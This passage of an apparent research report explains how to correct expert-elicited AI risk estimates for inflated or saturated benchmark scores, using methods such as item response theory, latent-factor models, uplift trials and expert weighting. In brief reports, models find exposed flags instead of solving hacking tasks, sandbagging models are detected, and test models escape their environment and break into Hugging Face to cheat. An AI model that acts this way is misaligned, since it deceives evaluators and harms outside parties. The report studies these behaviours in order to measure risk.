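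Most tornado research is about the general public, while the readers of AI risk estimates are often specialists. Specialists can ask how a test works and how likely the hazard is when the test raises an alarm. That should help if they respond like the students who saw the chance of freezing. But specialists also know more about score inflation, so they may be quicker to discount a high score.

The hazard also changes much faster in AI. Suppose dangerous models become more common, rising from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4, while the test still flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Out of 400 models, it would raise 185 alarms, and 95 would be correct. An evaluator who had learned from earlier models that only one alarm in seven was correct would dismiss many of these alarms, although about half would be correct.

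## How can an elicited probability be corrected without asking the experts again?

Evaluators who know that a score is inflated can correct the resulting risk estimate instead of accepting or dismissing it. The experts' answers are still usable because Murray and colleagues asked them about a model's real skill. The error comes when the modeler uses the inflated score to choose among those answers, so the modeler can correct that step alone.

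### Reading the old mapping at a lower score

The quickest correction is to subtract the inflation from the score and look up the lower score in the experts' existing mapping from scores to probabilities. Suppose a model scores 80% on a hacking benchmark, and its logs show that it found a quarter of the flags it captured in exposed files. The modeler lowers the score to 60% and uses the experts' probability for that score.

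The correction works if somebody has measured the inflation on the same benchmark with similar models, the score is well below the maximum, and the mapping from score to probability is close to a straight line in that region. The experts must also not have already allowed for inflation.

A single discount for all models also requires that inflation be similar across them. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the scores of 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four general benchmarks. The two versions ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They also checked the method on models deliberately trained on test questions. This training widened the gap between original and reworded scores by 18.7 points, while training on ordinary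 practice questions did not widen it.

These results support a common discount but do not show how large it should be. Rewording can make questions harder for every model, so Xiao and Cheng subtract the gap they find for an ordinary version of Llama 2. If Llama 2 had also trained on some of the questions, the subtraction would hide that much inflation in every other model's score. The method is therefore good at finding models whose scores are more inflated than the rest, but a risk modeler needs to know the total inflation. It also misses models trained on reworded questions, which a comparison with newly written questions detected. None of the four benchmarks measures a dangerous skill.

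Lowering the score can go wrong even when the amount of inflation is known, because the lower score doesn't show which tasks the model really solved. Suppose a model gets 36 of Cybench's 40 flags, and reviewers find no attack or valid reasoning behind 11 of them, close to the 31% that Milner and colleagues measured. Murray and colleagues' conversion would place the model at the 25th-easiest task, as if the other 25 tasks were the 25 easiest. But if the 11 were easy puzzles with exposed flags, the model may have legitimately solved the 36th-easiest. A model that found an exposed flag may also have been able to attack the target, so it is safer to treat those 11 tasks as unanswered than as failed.

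Subtracting the average inflation from a score can also give the wrong probability when the mapping from scores to probabilities isn't a straight line. Suppose the experts gave a 30% probability of harm for scores up to 60 and 70% for anything higher. A model scores 80, and the inflation is equally likely to be 10 points or 30. Subtracting the average of 20 gives a score of 60, which maps to 30%. But the model's real score is equally likely to be 70 or 50, so the probability of harm is equally likely to be 70% or 30%, and the average is 50%.

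Correcting the probability by lowering the benchmark score is least suitable for a model with a perfect score. The model may be less skilled than its score suggests, but it may also be far more skilled than the benchmark can measure, and lowering the score accounts only for the first possibility.

### Putting skill between score and harm

A better method keeps every plausible level of skill in the calculation and weights each one by its probability:

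P(harm | score) = Σₖ P(harm | skill k) × P(skill k | score)

Σₖ means that the modeler calculates the product for each skill level k and adds the results. "Harm" can be any event the experts estimated, such as a gang getting its malware to run. The skill levels are the tasks the experts saw, in order of difficulty, plus one level for models that can do more than the hardest task.

P(harm | skill k) is the probability of harm the experts gave for a model whose real ability is at level k. The modeler does not change these probabilities. They also reflect the construct gap, because the experts had to judge how much puzzle-solving helps in a real attack.

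P(skill k | score) is the chance that a model with this score has skill level k, and these chances add up to one across the levels. Inflation changes this term by making lower skill levels more likely for a given score. The old method is the special case where the modeler gives one level a probability of one.

The formula assumes that once we know a model's skill, its score provides no further information about harm. This is mostly reasonable, since harm depends on what the model can do. One exception is a model that searches a puzzle's files until it finds the flag. The same ability helps in a break-in, because company networks contain stray passwords. The modeler could count it as a separate skill.

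Murray and colleagues built their cyber risk models as networks of linked quantities, in which the benchmark input can be a probability for each task instead of a single level. They suggest this option when the AI model's skill is uncertain or attackers use several AI models. A modeler can therefore use the formula by changing the input without changing the network's structure. The only thing missing is a level beyond the benchmark's hardest task.

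### A worked example with full marks

In this example with illustrative inputs, a model solves every task on a benchmark, and the old mapping gives a 50% chance that the gang succeeds. The right value is 35% if the score is inflated and 75% if the model's skill exceeds the benchmark's top level.

Suppose 16 models have taken the test. Ten have less skill than the top level requires, five are at the top level, and one is beyond it. Leaked answers let four of the ten weaker models get full marks, and the six stronger ones get full marks honestly. Of the ten models with full marks, four have inflated scores, five are at the top level and one is beyond it. For a new model about which we know only that it got full marks, the chances are therefore 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the corrected probability is

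0.4 × 35% + 0.5 × 50% + 0.1 × 75% = 46.5%

In the next table, the chance of inflation stays at 0.4 while the chance that the skill is beyond the top level rises. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far the three possible values typically lie from their average.

| Chance of inflated score | Chance of skill at top level | Chance of skill beyond it | Corrected probability | Standard deviation |
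|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 46.5% | 12 points |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 50% | 15 points |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 54% | 18 points |

The correction lowers the estimate in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and raises it in the third. Inflation would lower the answer by 15 points and extra skill would raise it by 25, so the estimate falls only if inflation is more than about 1.7 times (25/15) as likely as extra skill.

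The spread widens in every row because the old method treated the model's skill as known. This spread adds to the experts' own uncertainty, so the final range will also be wider unless the experts were much surer about the other levels than about the top one. In the second row, the estimate is still 50%, but there is now a 24% chance that the right value is 75%, so a modeler should report the spread along with the average.

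The pilot's experts gave no figure like the 75%, because their questions stopped at the hardest puzzle. Without asking them again, the modeler can only set limits on it. A more skilled model should help the gang at least as much as one at the top level, so the missing figure lies between 50% and 100%. The corrected probability is then between 44% and 49% in the first row, which is narrow enough to use, but between 44% and 64% in the third. When a model is probably more skilled than the benchmark can measure, the correction depends mostly on a number that nobody has elicited and that can't be derived from the old answers.

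### From test results to a spread of skill

Real data are never as tidy as 16 models of known skill. The usual tool for estimating skill from test results is item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that considers which questions someone got right as well as how many. In Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the basic formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (skill − difficulty)))

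A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its skill. The task's discrimination, a, sets how quickly the chance of success rises with skill. Given each task's difficulty and discrimination, the modeler can calculate how likely a model of any given skill is to produce the observed results. To get P(skill | score), the modeler multiplies that likelihood by the probability of each skill level before the test (the prior) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

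*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that success on a hard task affects such a skill estimate differently from success on an easy one, which could delay saturation. Two models that both score 90% may have quite different estimated skills if they failed different tasks. Models can also be compared even if they answered different tasks, so a modeler can leave out the 11 doubtful Cybench flags without counting them as failures.

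The amount a task tells us about a model's skill is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of success. For a task with a = 2, the information is 1 when the model has an even chance and 0.08 when it succeeds 98% of the time. Tasks that a model nearly always solves therefore say little about how good it is. Suppose one model succeeds on each of 40 independent tasks 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. The first has a 67% chance of solving all 40 in one run, and the second has a 96% chance. Full marks favour the second by only 1.4 to 1, although it fails a tenth as often.

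If a model solves every task, the formula alone fits best when the model's skill is infinite. Xiao and Cheng keep estimates finite for near-perfect scores by adding a prior that makes extreme skill unlikely. This is sensible, but the estimated chance of skill beyond the top level then comes mostly from the prior. A modeler should base the prior on other evidence, such as harder tests, rather than accept the software's default.

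Small samples can also make a question look highly discriminating by luck. Human exams often have thousands of candidates, but AI benchmarks usually have far more questions than models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for this problem by splitting 192 models into two halves and comparing their results on eight benchmarks of safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. On one refusal benchmark, the 25 questions that looked most discriminating in the first half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second. Priors that restrain extreme values raised this to 68%. A modeler with 40 hacking tasks and results from only a dozen recent models needs such priors even more.

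The same method can flag suspicious results. If a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, its results are unlikely given its estimated skill. In human exams, such patterns can indicate cheating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this method to detect models that had been told to act with unusual caution during parts of a test. They caught at least 80% of these cases while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models, but they did not test whether the method detects leaked answers. OpenAI's o3 showed a similar pattern on BountyBench, where three of the five tasks it solved were among the harder ones, but ranking the tasks' difficulty poorly could also produce this pattern. The method can't flag a model that solves every task, because it relies on failures on easier tasks.

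### What a leaked task can still show

A leak gives a model a chance of success that has nothing to do with skill. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains a version of the formula with room for this:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (skill − difficulty)))

On a multiple-choice question, c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.2 with five options. On a hacking task, a modeler can set c to the chance of getting the flag without an attack.

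Suppose a weak model has a 10% chance of solving a task honestly and a strong model has a 90% chance. A success is then nine times as likely from the strong model. If each model also has a 40% chance of finding the flag when it can't solve the task, the weak model succeeds 46% of the time and the strong one 94%, so a success is only about twice as likely from the strong model. A failure is as informative as before, because it is still nine times as likely from the weak model (54% against 6%).

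Reading the logs is worthwhile because a modeler who finds that a success followed a real attack can set c close to zero for that success, which restores most of its value as evidence. Discounting the total score would give that success the same weight as one copied from a website.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, combine leaks and saturation in a single formula for how well a task separates leading models:

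discriminating power = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

φ is highest when the task's difficulty matches the ability of the leading models, and falls when the task is too easy or too hard. Exposure measures, from 0 to 1, how predictable the task has become through leaks or through developers training for it. A task with an exposure of 0.4 keeps 60% of its discriminating power. In the example with the weak and strong models, a 40% chance of finding the flag removes more than 40% of the information in a typical result, so the formula may understate the loss.

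Their model also divides the error in a score into noise and bias. Noise shrinks as a benchmark gets better at separating AI models, but the bias from leaks is a separate term. Adding more tasks with the same weakness will therefore make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Esposito and Zhang expect easy tasks to leak more often than hard ones, because specialists write the hard tasks and fewer people see them. If so, a modeler should trust results on the hard tasks more. The pattern is doubtful for hacking benchmarks built from old contests, since players also publish solutions to hard puzzles. The paper is theoretical, so someone would have to check the pattern on each benchmark.

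### Combining several tests

Results from other tests can show whether full marks on one benchmark reflect real skill. The simplest way to combine tests is a latent-factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores, f is a shorter list of underlying skills, L describes how strongly each score depends on each skill, and e is whatever affects only one test. If answers leaked for Cybench but not for other hacking tests, most of the inflation would end up in e and have little effect on the estimate of skill. If answers leaked for all the tests, the inflation would raise the estimate of skill.

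Underlying factors are hard to interpret. Kearns fitted a model of this kind to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles. A single factor explained 72% of the variation the tests had in common. It rose with a language model's parameter count, so it may have measured size more than any particular ability. When Kearns included size and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. A version with the curve but without size gave nearly the same factors, so most of the change came from the curve.

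The new model also predicted scores on unseen puzzles somewhat better than an existing method (average squared error of 1.16 versus 1.47), but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The experts in the cyber pilot gave probabilities for models with a certain hacking skill. If the factor a modeler calls "hacking" mostly measures model size, those probabilities don't apply to that factor.

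Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% as the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty grows. Because easy and hard benchmarks share a scale, results on the hard ones can separate models that get full marks on the easy ones. A risk modeler could place Cybench's hardest task on such a scale and calculate the probability that a new model's capability is above it, which the worked example set at 0.1, 0.24 and 0.4.

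Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images. A general scale would understate the hacking ability of a model that is unusually good at hacking, so a risk modeler should combine hacking tests only with each other, as Epoch AI did in the index that separated Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5.

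Combined estimates can be more precise for the newest models than for older ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes a combined scale on which the typical standard error fell from 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models to 0.084 for the most capable fifth. Its authors had expected saturation to produce the opposite pattern, but the error was smaller for leading models because companies and leaderboards run them on more tests. A small standard error does not rule out bias from leaks that affect all the tests in the same direction.

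### Evidence from how a model solved the tasks

When a model has full marks on a benchmark, its transcripts (records of how it worked) may still show how skilled it is. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), whose authors include researchers at AISI, tested this on 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers used only successful transcripts from tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. An AI judge compared the transcripts in pairs, and the researchers used the comparisons to predict each model's skill on harder tasks. For hacking, they used Cybench and InterCode.

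Across hacking, programming, science and mathematics, the predictions had about a fifth of the error of a simple baseline. The baseline was easy to beat because it assigned each new model the average skill of models from the previous six months. A trend line that allowed for progress might have done much better. Still, three other ways of using the transcripts did not clearly beat the baseline, so the pairwise comparisons seem to provide useful information.

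For hacking, the method needs nearly the whole transcript. Hiding either the model's reasoning or its tool use almost quadrupled the error, and outside modelers often can't see the reasoning of the leading commercial models. Someone would also have to remove transcripts in which the model found the flag without an attack, or the judge could mistake a quick lookup for skill.

The method has also failed on a new kind of model. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. That test covered science and mathematics, not hacking, for which the record goes back only to late 2025. A modeler who relies on transcripts could therefore underestimate the chance of skill beyond the benchmark when a new kind of model has raised that chance.

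### Looking for discounts the experts already made

Before using any of these methods, a modeler should read the experts' reasons to check whether they already lowered their probabilities because they doubted that models really solve the puzzles. If they did, correcting for inflation would discount for the same doubt twice. Doubts about anything else don't overlap with the correction.

Murray and colleagues found the simulated experts much more pessimistic than the human experts about the usefulness of AI models that solve all of Cybench, because the benchmark consists only of contest puzzles. That doubt concerns the construct gap rather than leaked flags, so a modeler can still correct the simulated experts' answers for leaks.

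An expert who already allowed for inflation may still have overlooked skill beyond the top level. In the worked example, the modeler should move the 0.4 for inflation to the top level and keep the 0.1 for extra skill. That gives 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 75% = 52.5%, six points more than the full correction. Each run of Murray and colleagues' simulation uses only one expert's answers, so the modeler can easily treat experts differently. When an expert's reasons are missing or unclear, as they often were in the pilot, the modeler can calculate the result both ways.

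A reviewer may catch mistakes at this stage. Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the twelve baseline probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and the expert objected to all three. One expert and three numbers are weak evidence, but such a review takes far less time than a new elicitation.

### Drawing the skill once for each simulated attack

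A model that is better than its score suggests will probably be better at several steps of an attack, so each run of the simulation should draw one skill level and use it for every step. Suppose an attack has five steps, the illustrative values apply to each, and the three skill levels have probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Method | Chance that all five steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Score taken at face value (50% per step) | 3.1% |
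| Skill drawn separately for each step | 2.2% |
| Skill drawn once for the whole attack | 4.1% |

Separate draws for each step let high and low values cancel out. They almost never put the model beyond the top level at every step, although this should happen in one run out of ten. The attack succeeds in 24% of those runs (0.75⁵), and those successes account for more than half of the 4.1%.

The correction therefore lowers the estimate for one step from 50% to 46.5% but raises the estimate for the whole attack from 3.1% to 4.1%. With these inputs, it raises the estimate for any attack with four or more steps. The direction also depends on the chance of success per step for skill beyond the top level, which nobody elicited. If that chance were 60% instead of 75%, the correction would lower the estimate for the whole attack to 2.6%.

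In Murray and colleagues' networks, all the factors that depend on Cybench use the same benchmark level in each run, so they would automatically share a single draw. BountyBench is a separate input. If the modeler drew the two benchmark levels independently, some runs would combine a very high level on one with a low level on the other. When one cause affects several steps, Murray and colleagues recommend a common parent, meaning one quantity on which the others depend. A modeler could make the AI model's general hacking skill the parent of both benchmark levels. The two levels should still be able to differ somewhat, because a model can be better at exploiting software than at moving through a network.

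### Reporting a range of inflation

Estimates of inflation vary so much between studies that a single corrected number would look more certain than it is. The modeler should repeat the calculation with low and high values for the chance of inflation and for the chance of skill beyond the benchmark. For the illustrative example, with one skill draw per attack, the results are:

| Chance of inflated score | Chance of skill beyond top level | One step | Five steps |
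|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 49.5% | 4.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 43.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 57% | 10.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 51% | 9.8% |

For a five-step attack, tripling the chance of inflation lowers the estimate by roughly a tenth to a quarter. Raising the chance of extra skill from 0.1 to 0.4 more than doubles the estimate. The modeler should vary the 75% too, since it has a large effect on the last two rows.

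A range like this also shows whether the uncertainty matters for a decision. If a safeguard is justified whenever the chance of a successful attack is above 1%, all four rows are above the cut-off, and there is no need to settle how inflated the score is. If the cut-off is 5%, the decision depends on whether the model's skill exceeds what the benchmark can measure, and hardly at all on inflation. The next test should then use harder tasks, because another count of leaked answers would not change the decision.

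## When should experts be asked again, and about what evidence?

In the worked example with full marks, the corrected estimate depended heavily on the gang's chance of success with an AI model too skilled for the benchmark to measure. Nobody had elicited that probability, and experts have to supply it. A modeler who goes back to them can also ask about better evidence than a benchmark score.

### Signs that a mapping is past repair

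The clearest sign that experts should be asked again is that the best models have reached the benchmark's maximum score, which can happen within months. ExploitBench still had plenty of room for higher scores when Epoch AI used it to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on it, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

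According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored only 39% on ExploitBench tasks from June to August 2026. The newer tasks may be harder, but with a gap of 61 points, the modeler has to choose between the experts' answers for a model that solves every task and their answers for one that fails most of them. The estimate depends mostly on that choice. If the gap also differs between models, those with the same public score differ in skill, and no single curve can fit them.

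A mapping also needs replacing when the benchmark ranks models differently from harder tests. Suppose model A beats model B on puzzles, but B completes more attacks on simulated networks. Any curve that rises with the puzzle score gives A the higher risk. One reversal may be due to chance, so the modeler should check whether several harder tests agree.

A score can be useless because of how the model got its answers. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from a Washington think tank, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Discounting the stolen answers would lower the estimate of the models' skill, but breaking into a real company through an unknown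 flaw is better evidence of hacking skill than solving a puzzle.

Experts don't need to be asked again just because a new model is released. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes on biology benchmarks compared with earlier models, with no distinct jump. An estimate made for the model's predecessor probably still applies to GPT-6.2 Astra.

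### Asking about the result of a trial

Researchers could ask experts to estimate risk assuming that an uplift trial had a certain result. Leaked test answers can hardly affect such a trial, because participants have to carry out lab work, such as keeping cells alive. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a 2026 repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models, and to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak for several possible results.

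Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers a more demanding result, in which a trial finds that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel judges that AI also helps write satisfactory attack plans. Righetti estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker would then cause an epidemic, assuming no new safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

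| Who estimated | Supposed result | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters | 25% succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters | Half succeed | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Righetti | 10 points more can make influenza, and AI helps plan attacks | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same as above | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The forecasters' medians lie close to a straight line, and each percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points of outbreak risk. If 15% of the AI group succeeded in the next trial, a modeler could use that line to estimate a risk of about 0.5% without another survey. With 77 people in that group, the true success rate could plausibly be between 7% and 23%, which corresponds to a risk of roughly 0.35% to 0.65%. Disagreement among the forecasters creates much more uncertainty than the sample size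 does.

Righetti's increase is about twice as large as the forecasters' first one, although the assumed rise in success is only half as large. But the two conditions are very different, because making influenza is harder than completing Active Site's core tasks and Righetti's attacker also gets help with planning. In Righetti's model, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, partly because most of the newly able people are science graduates, whom Righetti considers much less likely to try than biologists with doctorates.

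This comparison shows that a question has to describe the trial precisely. Active Site's participants made a harmless virus, so anyone who uses Righetti's figures has to judge how many of them could have made influenza. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected the two abilities to be strongly correlated, but nobody has tested this. A trial that measured an easier outcome would bring back the construct gap. For example, CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, which is much easier than recovering one.

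Participants in a trial may also use AI less skilfully than a practised attacker would, so an expert who takes the result at face value may underestimate the risk.

### Asking about an ability in the real world

Experts can also give estimates for an ability that is described to them, even if nobody has tested it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, does this for worms, which are malware that spreads by itself from one computer to another. Two of the most damaging worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, appeared in 2017, soon after somebody leaked attack tools built by the US National Security Agency.

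Halstead and Righetti call such tools elite exploits. These exploits work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and spread without anyone clicking on a link. Building one is much harder than the rest of the work on a worm, so AI could make the most difference there. The survey asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to build an elite exploit. It also asked them to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

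The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% under this condition, about 3.5 times the baseline. The median superforecaster said 15%, about three times the baseline.

The condition doesn't include a benchmark, so inflated scores can't distort the link between the ability and the harm. They can still distort the modeler's judgment of whether the condition has been met. Halstead and Righetti do not think it has, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong hacking safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos, without such safeguards, would meet it.

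A modeler can include this doubt openly. Suppose the chance that the condition holds is 30%. The experts' baseline was about 12%, so the estimate is

0.3 × 41% + 0.7 × 12% ≈ 21%

This is probably slightly too low, because a model that falls just short of the condition would also help some attackers.

Conditional estimates can also remain valid after forecasts of when the condition will be met turn out wrong. Before Mythos Preview came out, the median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. That doesn't change how much damage the respondents would expect if the condition were met, though changes in how well companies defend themselves would.

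### Ranges, incidents and unpublished experiments

A cyber range requires a model to carry out a whole attack, so remembering the solution to one puzzle is not enough. Experts also seem to learn more from realistic tasks. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the estimated damage rose much more with scores on BountyBench, which uses real flaws, than with scores on Cybench. But like any other test, a range can become saturated or have its solutions leak, and Mythos Preview has already completed both of AISI's ranges. Nobody defends the networks in those ranges, so experts would also have to estimate how much a defender changes the result.

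Incident records don't depend on test scores, but their figures can be inflated too. One list of past worm attacks puts the damage from SoBig (2003) at $65 billion and from MyDoom (2004) at $67 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider both figures far too high. Nobody can check how the original sources calculated them, and some of the companies that published such numbers may have had a reason to exaggerate. The list can still show that worm attacks became rarer after 2005, because there is no obvious reason for the exaggeration to have changed over time.

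Serious incidents are also rare. Halstead and Righetti count only two data-damaging worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion. That suggests a rate of about 13% a year, but it is little help in estimating how AI changes the rate. A clear increase would appear in the record only after the harm had happened.

Records of how people use AI are available sooner. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which some benchmarks present as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how often people make such requests. For example, if a model answers 4.9% of hateful requests and these make up 0.14% of all queries, it answers about seven hateful requests per 100,000 queries. This gives the frequency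 of harmful answers, but an expert still has to judge how much harm follows. The method also works badly for rare attackers who hide their purpose.

In biology, developers can test models on unpublished experimental results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of one such test, Bio-Probe, from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which appeared on 17 November. OpenAI collected 21 private results from seven academics, who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

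A model can't have memorised results that were never public, so Bio-Probe should resist contamination until the academics publish. Its main weakness is that it has only 21 hypotheses. If half of them were right, a model that guessed at random would still get at least 14 correct about 9% of the time. Results from the same academic may also resemble one another, which leaves less independent evidence. Predicting an experiment's result is a different skill from carrying the experiment out, so experts would need to say which attackers better predictions would help. They might help a trained team choosing between designs more than a beginner.

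The system card also covers a simulated laboratory test by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning. Experts could help decide that before the next model takes the test.

### One step at a time, or the whole risk at once?

SaferAI asks experts about each step of an attack separately. The alternative is to show them everything known about the AI model and ask how much damage they expect in a year.

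The best argument for asking experts to estimate the total directly is that multiplying the steps can leave out factors that matter more than any single step. SaferAI's models ignore the extra criminals that a profitable attack attracts. They also ignore how defenders respond, though defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. An expert who estimates the total can consider all of this, as well as evidence that benchmark scores don't contain. Critics of the stepwise method add that agreement on narrow questions may be misleading. Experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree with how the modeler combined the steps, and the final figure does not show that disagreement.

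SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question leads them to imagine different scenarios without noticing. The stepwise method also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix. A standard textbook on elicitation cites three studies in support of narrow questions, but the newest is from 1996. SaferAI also acknowledges that combining the answers may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain.

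Halstead and Righetti used both methods. Their risk model has only three parts for each type of attacker, which are the ability to launch a worm, the willingness to do so and the damage. They kept it simple because simple models often forecast as well as complex ones when data are scarce. Under the condition about elite exploits, the model's estimate of yearly damage rises by roughly $1–10 billion. The direct questions gave these medians for 2026:

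| Direct question | Experts, baseline | Experts, with the ability | Superforecasters, baseline | Superforecasters, with the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The baselines in the second row are implausible, because data-damaging worms have caused only about $1 billion of damage a year since 2009. Halstead and Righetti calculated that the baselines in the first row imply about $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters. The two questions cover slightly different events, but that is unlikely to explain a six- to tenfold difference. The increases were much more consistent, between 3 and 4.5 times in both rows. Direct answers therefore seem more reliable about how much an ability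 changes the risk than about how large the risk is.

Halstead and Righetti supplied their model's damage figures themselves, partly from past attacks. That makes the results' fit with the past less surprising, so the fit doesn't clearly favor the stepwise method.

Experts who are asked a direct question can also allow for inflated scores themselves, though the modeler may then correct for the inflation again. It makes sense to ask both questions, tell the experts whatever is known about inflation, and have them write down any discount they apply. SaferAI hopes to use direct estimates to check where its stepwise models are unrealistic.

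### Whom to ask, and how to weight the answers

Few people know enough to estimate every part of a risk. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about attackers, but estimated the damage themselves because it depends more on economics. Virologists know which steps are difficult, yet they overestimated how well beginners would do. People who teach beginners might predict that better, and forecasters may be better at estimating the overall risk.

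The usual way to combine answers is to take the median or a simple average. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The modeler knows the answers to these questions and the experts do not. For each one, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, chosen so that the truth should be below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value 50% of the time and below the high value 95% of the time. The weight is then

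weight = calibration × information

An expert's calibration is the probability that someone whose ranges were exactly right would, by chance, miss the expected shares by at least as much as the expert did. Information is higher when the ranges are narrower, so an expert can't earn a large weight by giving very wide ones. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. The true value falls outside Anna's range once and outside Ben's four times, twice above and twice below. If the other true values are spread fairly evenly around each expert's middle estimates, Anna's calibration score is about 0.68 and Ben's is about 0.10. If their ranges are equally narrow, Anna's answers count almost seven times as much as Ben's.

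The method depends on test questions that resemble the real one. Parry and colleagues similarly ranked their forecasters on 12 questions about the Active Site trial, using a score that rewards accuracy and narrow ranges. The top 15 consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Using only their answers would halve the later estimate of outbreak risk, from 0.2% to 0.1%.

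That would be too strong a conclusion from one trial. Someone who doubted that beginners could do laboratory work would have done well on many of the 12 questions, even without knowing more about outbreaks. A better set of questions would also cover past accidents, the speed of police investigations and the results of other trials.

Performance weighting is riskier with small panels. Only four cybersecurity experts answered Halstead and Righetti's second survey, so weighting by performance could have let one or two people decide the result. Halstead and Righetti point out that a group's median is usually more accurate than its individual members, but they also cite a recent study that attributes most of the accuracy of prediction markets to a few skilled traders. Until modelers have more varied test questions, they should report the equally weighted result first, followed by the performance-weighted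 one.

### What trials cost, and how often to run them

Asking experts takes less money and time than producing new evidence for them. SaferAI's elicitation for one scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and a team of four worked on it for more than a year.

That price is comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. A benchmark is cheaper to reuse, because testers can run it on every new model. But it loses much of its value once models outscore experts, which now often takes only months. METR considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money.

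Trials are also too slow to inform release decisions. Four new leading models came out during Active Site's trial. By contrast, SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after receiving access on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

METR therefore suggests running trials separately from releases, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model in between. Suppose a trial finds that a model scoring 60 on a benchmark raises beginners' success by 5 points and one scoring 80 raises it by 10. A modeler would expect a new model scoring 70 to raise it by about 7.5 points. The scores may all be inflated, but this affects the estimate little if the inflation stays the same, because the trial has linked the inflated scores to real results. The link no longer holds if a later model has seen more leaked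 answers, and the benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score 100.

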